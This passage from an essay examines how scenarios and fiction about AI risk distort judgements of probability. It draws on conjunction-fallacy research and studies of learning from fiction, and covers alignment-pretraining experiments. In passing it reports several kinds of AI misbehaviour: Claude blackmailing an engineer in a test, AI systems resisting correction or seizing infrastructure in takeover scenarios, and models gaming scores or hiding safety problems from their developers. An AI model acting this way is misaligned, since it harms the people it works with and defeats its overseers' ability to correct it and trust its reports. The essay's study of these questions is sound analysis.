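A motive also makes an act seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave students a sketch of a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank several possible conclusions of the investigation by probability. For half the students, one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, and for the rest it was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police. The version with the motive ranked higher, although it can't be more probable, because it describes only one of the ways he could have killed an employee.

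This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy: judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. Tversky and Kahneman found it in forecasts too. In 1982, they asked people how likely certain events were in 1983. Some people judged only the outcome, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause:

| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
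| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union break off relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The people who judged how likely a break in relations was were attending a forecasting conference, and most were professional analysts. Each group saw only one version, so, as Yudkowsky notes in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, nobody could have taken the short version to mean "a break without an invasion". He then invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. Readers can also count the details in the story of Sable, the AI in his book with Soares.

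A reader who finds every step of a story likely may feel that the whole story is likely, even when it is not. Suppose a story about AI has five steps: a company automates its research, the resulting system has a goal nobody intended, it hides the goal, it gains control of important infrastructure, and people fail to stop it. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, so the whole story would probably not happen.

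Picturing an event can also make it seem more probable. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter win thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford win. In a second experiment, with 93 students, imagining a good season for a college football team made people more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) report that merely specifying a future event can make it seem more likely.

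The effect may depend on how easy the event is to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, describe earlier studies in which people who imagined being arrested came to think it more likely to happen to them. But as the title indicates, imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. A permanent loss of human control is harder to picture than an arrest, so readers who struggle to imagine it could end up less worried than before.

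### One path among many

Defenders of scenarios can reply that each scenario is only one path to an outcome. Suppose there are 20 mutually exclusive ways people could lose control of AI, each with a 1% chance. Any one scenario is 99% likely to be wrong, but the total risk is 20%. If researchers ruled one out, the total would still be about 19%. So a critic who shows that Sable's plan wouldn't work, or that *AI 2027* has the wrong dates, has shown little about the overall danger.

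Tversky and Kahneman support part of this reply. They warn that scenarios make outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A vivid story about Sable could therefore lead readers to overestimate the chance of that exact disaster and underestimate the overall chance of disaster.

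The reply that a story shows only one of 20 paths to a bad outcome has limits. Somebody has to show that the other 19 exist, and the paths may share a step. For example, all 20 may require an AI system to resist correction, in which case none would happen if companies could reliably prevent that. Critics would learn more by examining the shared steps than by mocking the details. Many paths also lead to a good outcome, but writers seldom describe them at the same length.

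### Facts picked up along the way

A detective in a thriller might remark that a chatbot copies each answer from a stored document. This is wrong, because a language model composes its answer piece by piece. But the remark has little to do with the murder she is investigating, so viewers have no reason to question it.

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories containing real-world information. Readers relied on the stories as a source of facts, even when a story contradicted something relatively well known. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people answered general knowledge questions, read stories that gave wrong answers to some of them, and then took another test. They repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had first answered correctly with the highest confidence. Knowing a fact beforehand doesn't seem to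 protect readers, since the stories misled people just as much whether or not they had known the right answer.

In the first experiment in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), by Marsh and Fazio, students who were warned that the stories might contain errors relied on the stories just as much as those who weren't. Using stories written for younger readers, which should have left students with more attention for spotting mistakes, made no difference either. Students repeated fewer errors only in the third experiment, where they pressed a key whenever they noticed one while reading, and even then they still repeated some.

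People can remember that a claim came from a story without rejecting it. *Memory of Fictional Information* calls telling fact from fiction a fundamental human ability and notes that children begin to play pretend at around 12 months. But Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, found that only the older children in their study repeated story errors on a later test, although they were better than the younger ones at remembering where they had heard things.

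People can learn true facts from stories as well as false ones. In one study, children of all ages answered more questions correctly after hearing the right answer in a story. The accuracy of small details therefore matters more than most scriptwriters would assume. The experiments tested general knowledge, so we can't be sure that claims about AI would spread in the same way, but most people know less about how a chatbot works than about ordinary quiz subjects.

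Besides warning students, teachers can ask them to check a story's claims. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) cites several studies in which people who checked the truth of what they read picked up less misinformation. A class could watch a film about AI with a list of its technical claims and mark each one true or false as it comes up. This would spoil the film somewhat, since it is hard to check claims and stay absorbed in the story.

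### Harms without a plot

Suppose the software in Denise Hall's city has two faults. One wrongly stops payments to 1,200 households, each of which loses £600 before the city corrects the mistake. The other underpays all 30,000 households by £2 a month. Each fault costs tenants £720,000 in a year. A reporter could write about Denise for a week, but few people would read about a tenant who was £2 short. The first fault is worse, because losing £600 at once can cost someone their home, but the second is also serious, and it might go on for years because no tenant loses enough to make a news story.

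Slow changes are also hard to dramatise. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, says in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that the most likely dangerous futures are ones in which very few people still understand the most important areas of life. Such a future has no single event for a director to film. People may also lose skills as they come to depend on AI. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, only one speaker argued that this could erode civilisation's knowledge beyond recovery.

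Even harms that have already happened may not attract wide attention. *Position* cites 2020 research by Neri and Cozman, which found that actual harms from AI did not set off viral posts on social media. Since then, the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine have received enormous coverage. But those were deaths of named teenagers, so they don't suggest that a gradual harm would get the same attention.

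Reading about AI catastrophes doesn't always distract people from present harms. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, participants still put present harms first after reading about extinction, but those harms already had names and plenty of news coverage.

A writer can give a slow change a plot by returning to the same place:

> In 2027, a clerk at the benefits office overruled the software about twice a day. In 2031, she did it twice a year, and her manager asked her to explain both cases. In 2036, a tenant brought in a payslip with the same wages printed twice. The new clerk saw that something was wrong and asked his colleagues who knew how to overrule the software. They all suggested the woman who had retired in the spring.

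This story is about a man who can't find anyone to ask, and it has no villain or disaster. It can still mislead, because it compresses nine years into a paragraph. Readers may imagine they would notice such a change, although the people in the office didn't.

### "You've seen too many films"

A true warning can lose credibility if it resembles a film. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with addressable concerns about bias and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* argued more carefully that a century of fiction about robot takeovers has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step.

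The best evidence that such dismissals do harm comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter reports that scientists worried about these weapons asked disarmament groups for help, but the groups turned them away because they feared people would see the issue as science fiction. The groups did not launch a campaign until 2013, about six years after the first warnings.

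The fear had some basis. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in arguments on the floor, but supporters of the weapons brought up science fiction to call the campaign hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

This shows that people in the debate used the resemblance to films against their opponents and that it delayed at least one campaign, but not that the public was persuaded. In a survey of Americans who disagreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, only about 3% of those explaining their answer mentioned science fiction, while 36% said other problems were more important. People don't always know their own reasons, but campaigners may worry about the comparison with films more than its influence on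 voters justifies.

Dismissing a fear about AI because it came from a film is poor reasoning. Films have also shown floods, epidemics and asteroid strikes, all of which can happen. Learning that a fear came from a film is a reason to look for better evidence, which may still support the fear.

Campaigners have tried two responses. One is to deny any likeness to *The Terminator*, which skluug considers dishonest when the speaker thinks machines might exterminate humanity. It may also fail, because an audience that hears the denial and then a description of something very like the film will wonder what the speaker is hiding. The other is to mention the film first and move on. The weapons campaign took the name "killer robots", which the press would have used anyway, and chose a friendly robot called David Wreckham as its mascot. Its press releases moved quickly from the name to legal and technical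 arguments.

A familiar film can even help. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention at about the time when work on detecting asteroids was gaining political support. But the films came soon after a real impact, when astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in an academic review, argues more broadly that fiction lets the public consider whether a frightening idea is plausible. People may then take a far-fetched fear more seriously, or drop an unfounded one.

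### Stories in the training data

Stories about AI now reach language models as well as people, because companies train the models on huge collections of text that include novels, film summaries and essays about AI turning on its makers. Some researchers worry that a model told to act as an AI assistant will behave like the AIs in that text, so that warnings help to produce the behaviour they describe.

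Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary internet text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including mentions of fictional villains such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. All four then answered questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation, with one good and one bad option. The table shows how often each chose the bad one:

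| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to other situations. After further training of the kind companies use to make models safe and helpful, the effect reversed, and the model that had seen extra bad behaviour chose bad options less often than the ordinary one. The good examples had a much larger effect, and most of it remained after this training.

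These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the added documents also included imitation research papers, news reports and textbook chapters. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world.

Anthropic has studied the question in its own, larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) returned to the test in which Claude blackmailed an engineer. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI character to, an expectation it most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

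They then trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many only described an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly. Adding about 12,000 of them to other training documents reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In one experiment, training on such stories and a large set of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

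Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) emphasised the cause of the bad behaviour, but the experiments are better evidence for the remedy. Stories can correct a model's behaviour without showing what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know which feature of the stories made them work, and they warn that their tests cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave.

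Novelists and campaigners have little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. Developers decide what goes into the training data, and in experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of AI behaving well worked better than removing examples of it behaving badly. The harm to the public from never hearing a warning would also outweigh any improvement in a model's behaviour.

### What storytellers owe their audience

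A story can persuade people partly because they argue with it less. Someone who uses a story for that reason has a duty to be honest about doing so, especially if the audience thinks it is being informed. A useful test is whether the writer would be comfortable with readers knowing which parts are there for effect.

Storytellers should at least label fiction as fiction, which would have prevented much of the confusion over the Air Force colonel's imaginary drone. But the experiments with warnings found that a label at the top is weak protection. *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* adds that readers often ignore labels that don't interrupt them, and that when only some messages carry a warning, people may assume that the rest are accurate. A note explaining which of the story's main claims are real should therefore help more than the words "a work of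 fiction".

Writers can also say how likely they think the events are, but the wording matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When they asked how many men in a sample of 100 fit each description, only 25% made the mistake. The five-step story could likewise say that out of 100 futures, the company automates its research in 80, the system also has an unintended goal in 64, hides the goal in 51, and gains control of infrastructure in 41, and people fail to stop it in 33.

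Any probability given for loss of control is a judgement, and experts disagree widely. A writer can still give a personal estimate and mention that others differ. Readers will form an impression of the likelihood even without a number, probably from the most vivid scene, so leaving the number out doesn't make a story neutral.

Showing more than one outcome makes it harder to mistake a scenario for a prophecy. But readers of a story with two endings, like *AI 2027*, may assume each has a 50% chance. The writer should say so if one ending is much more likely, or if the future will probably resemble neither.

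Here is a note that could follow the earlier scenario about the laboratory whose new model writes a safety assessment for its successor. The estimates are invented:

> The laboratory, its staff and all the figures are made up. AI systems really have learned to get high scores without doing the work, but we don't know of a case in which a model's own safety assessment hid serious problems from the company that launched it. Out of 100 possible futures, we expect something like this in about 20, and a close match to our story in fewer than one. In most of the others, engineers find the problems before the launch, or there are none to find. Several people who read a draft thought 20 was far too high.
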